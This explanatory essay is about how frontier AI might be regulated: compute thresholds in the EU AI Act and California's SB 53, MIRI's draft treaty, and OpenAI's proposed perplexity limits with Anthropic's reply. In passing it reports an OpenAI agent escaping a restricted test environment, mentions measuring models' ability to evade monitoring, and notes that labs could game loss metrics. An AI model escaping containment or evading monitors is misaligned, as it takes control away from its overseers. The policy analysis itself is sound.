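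Some of the rules make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up the work. The original model's compute also counts towards the total for a smaller model made from it by distillation or quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely), according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty can therefore begin before a run has finished.

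California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data or experiments.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Pretraining and post-training | Count | Count |
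| Synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Ablations and other small tests | Don't count, on the Commission's test | Not mentioned |
| Discarded large runs | Don't add to a later model's total, on the Commission's test | Not mentioned, but starting one can bring the company under the law |

The last entry follows from California's definition of a frontier developer, which covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A lab that abandons such a run may still have duties under the law, even though the run does not count toward its next model's compute total.

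Large amounts of research fall outside both laws. OpenAI's experiments in 2024 cost about $4.5 billion. At $2 per H100-hour and 20% utilisation, that paid for about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 160 times the EU threshold. Some of this compute went to large unreleased models, but a lab could divide the same amount into thousands of small tests, each well below both limits.

Thresholds can also miss released models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said that the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, and that Anthropic had recommended a threshold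 of 10²⁵ since June.

David Sacks, a technology investor, opposes the lower number. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. On H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $19 million, and one of 10²⁶ costs $190 million. A well-funded startup can already afford the smaller run, so he is right that the bill would cover more companies over time. But if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs, a threshold high enough to exclude startups will also exclude a growing number of dangerous models. Congress could instead limit the duties to companies above a certain size.

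### Limits on research

If small experiments can produce a more efficient method, a limit on large runs delays its use but doesn't stop anyone from finding it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Peter Barnett, drew this conclusion in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, half a percent of GPT-4.5's estimated compute, and monitor runs above 10²². Governments would also have to register clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents and place them under supervision.

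These limits alone would still allow a lot of research. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, enough to repeat the transformer paper's experiments more than 3,500 times. Barnett estimates that a cap of eight H100s would have prevented only about half of the innovations he studied. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

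Enforcement would be the hardest part. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell from a small training run whether a researcher is improving a medical tool or testing a new general method. The draft relies partly on interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, which work better in a company with hundreds of employees than in a group of three people renting a server. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat. A vague ban could discourage harmless work, including safety research that involves training models.

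Better algorithms make this problem worse over time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because the reported compute includes post-training. The worry seems premature for runs near 10²⁶ FLOP, which would still occupy about 32,000 H100s for four months. It is more serious for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need only about 320 for the same period. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that McCandlish's statement covered only "most" of the released models, so the largest ones may have used more compute.

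The losses from the treaty depend on how long it lasts. Companies could continue to sell existing AI systems, but the world would give up the medical, scientific and economic benefits of better ones, and investors would lose much of what they had paid for data centres. MIRI's researchers accept these losses because they think superintelligence built with current knowledge could cause human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will find the losses far too great. The researchers also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

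A much milder proposal would restrict AI's role in research. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Dario Amodei has suggested a waiting period after a lab trains a new model. During that period, the lab would not use frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI, but people could continue to run experiments. Outsiders would need a way to check compliance, and Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to its internal systems and data. The evaluators could use the same access to measure how much compute goes to experiments, a measurement that any limit on research would require.

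### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limits on a model's measured ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence of a model trained to predict a large body of data, so labs should compare how well their models predict. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a fair coin toss.

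Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants labs to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone in monitoring is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

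Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models on its own in September, after an agent escaped a restricted test environment, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position, which is its main reason for wanting rules that every lab follows. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

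A limit on perplexity has an advantage over one on compute because it accounts for better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a lab reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, the perplexity limit still applies. It could also cover unreleased models, including large derisking runs, since a lab can measure the loss of any model it trains. Labs could still use small experiments to look for better methods, as long as none of the resulting models crossed the limit.

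Comparing labs is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Labs could solve this part of the problem by measuring loss per character on the same text, although a model might have seen that text in training.

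### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called the article a valuable contribution, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, and that this would cost almost nothing.

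Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, labs could train smaller base models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The shift he predicts is very plausible, because a perplexity cap would in effect stall pretraining by agreement, and OpenAI favoured post-training during its own pause in 2025. It is less clear that the result would be more dangerous overall. A smaller base model has fewer capabilities for reinforcement learning to build on, and we can't tell from Kaplan's figures how far a lab could push reinforcement learning under a fixed cap.

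In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates that, among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same base-model perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for frontier labs, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if labs responded to a cap by concentrating on post-training, which would speed up the remaining progress.

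Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover more of what matters, but they are harder to make consistently, and a lab can make the first two only after it has trained the model. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the two men disagree mainly about how much weight perplexity should have.

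If a successor paradigm trained models by some method other than predicting text, those models might have no meaningful perplexity. A limit based on perplexity could then fail to cover the discovery that a pretraining stall was supposed to bring sooner. Tests of what the finished model can do would still apply.
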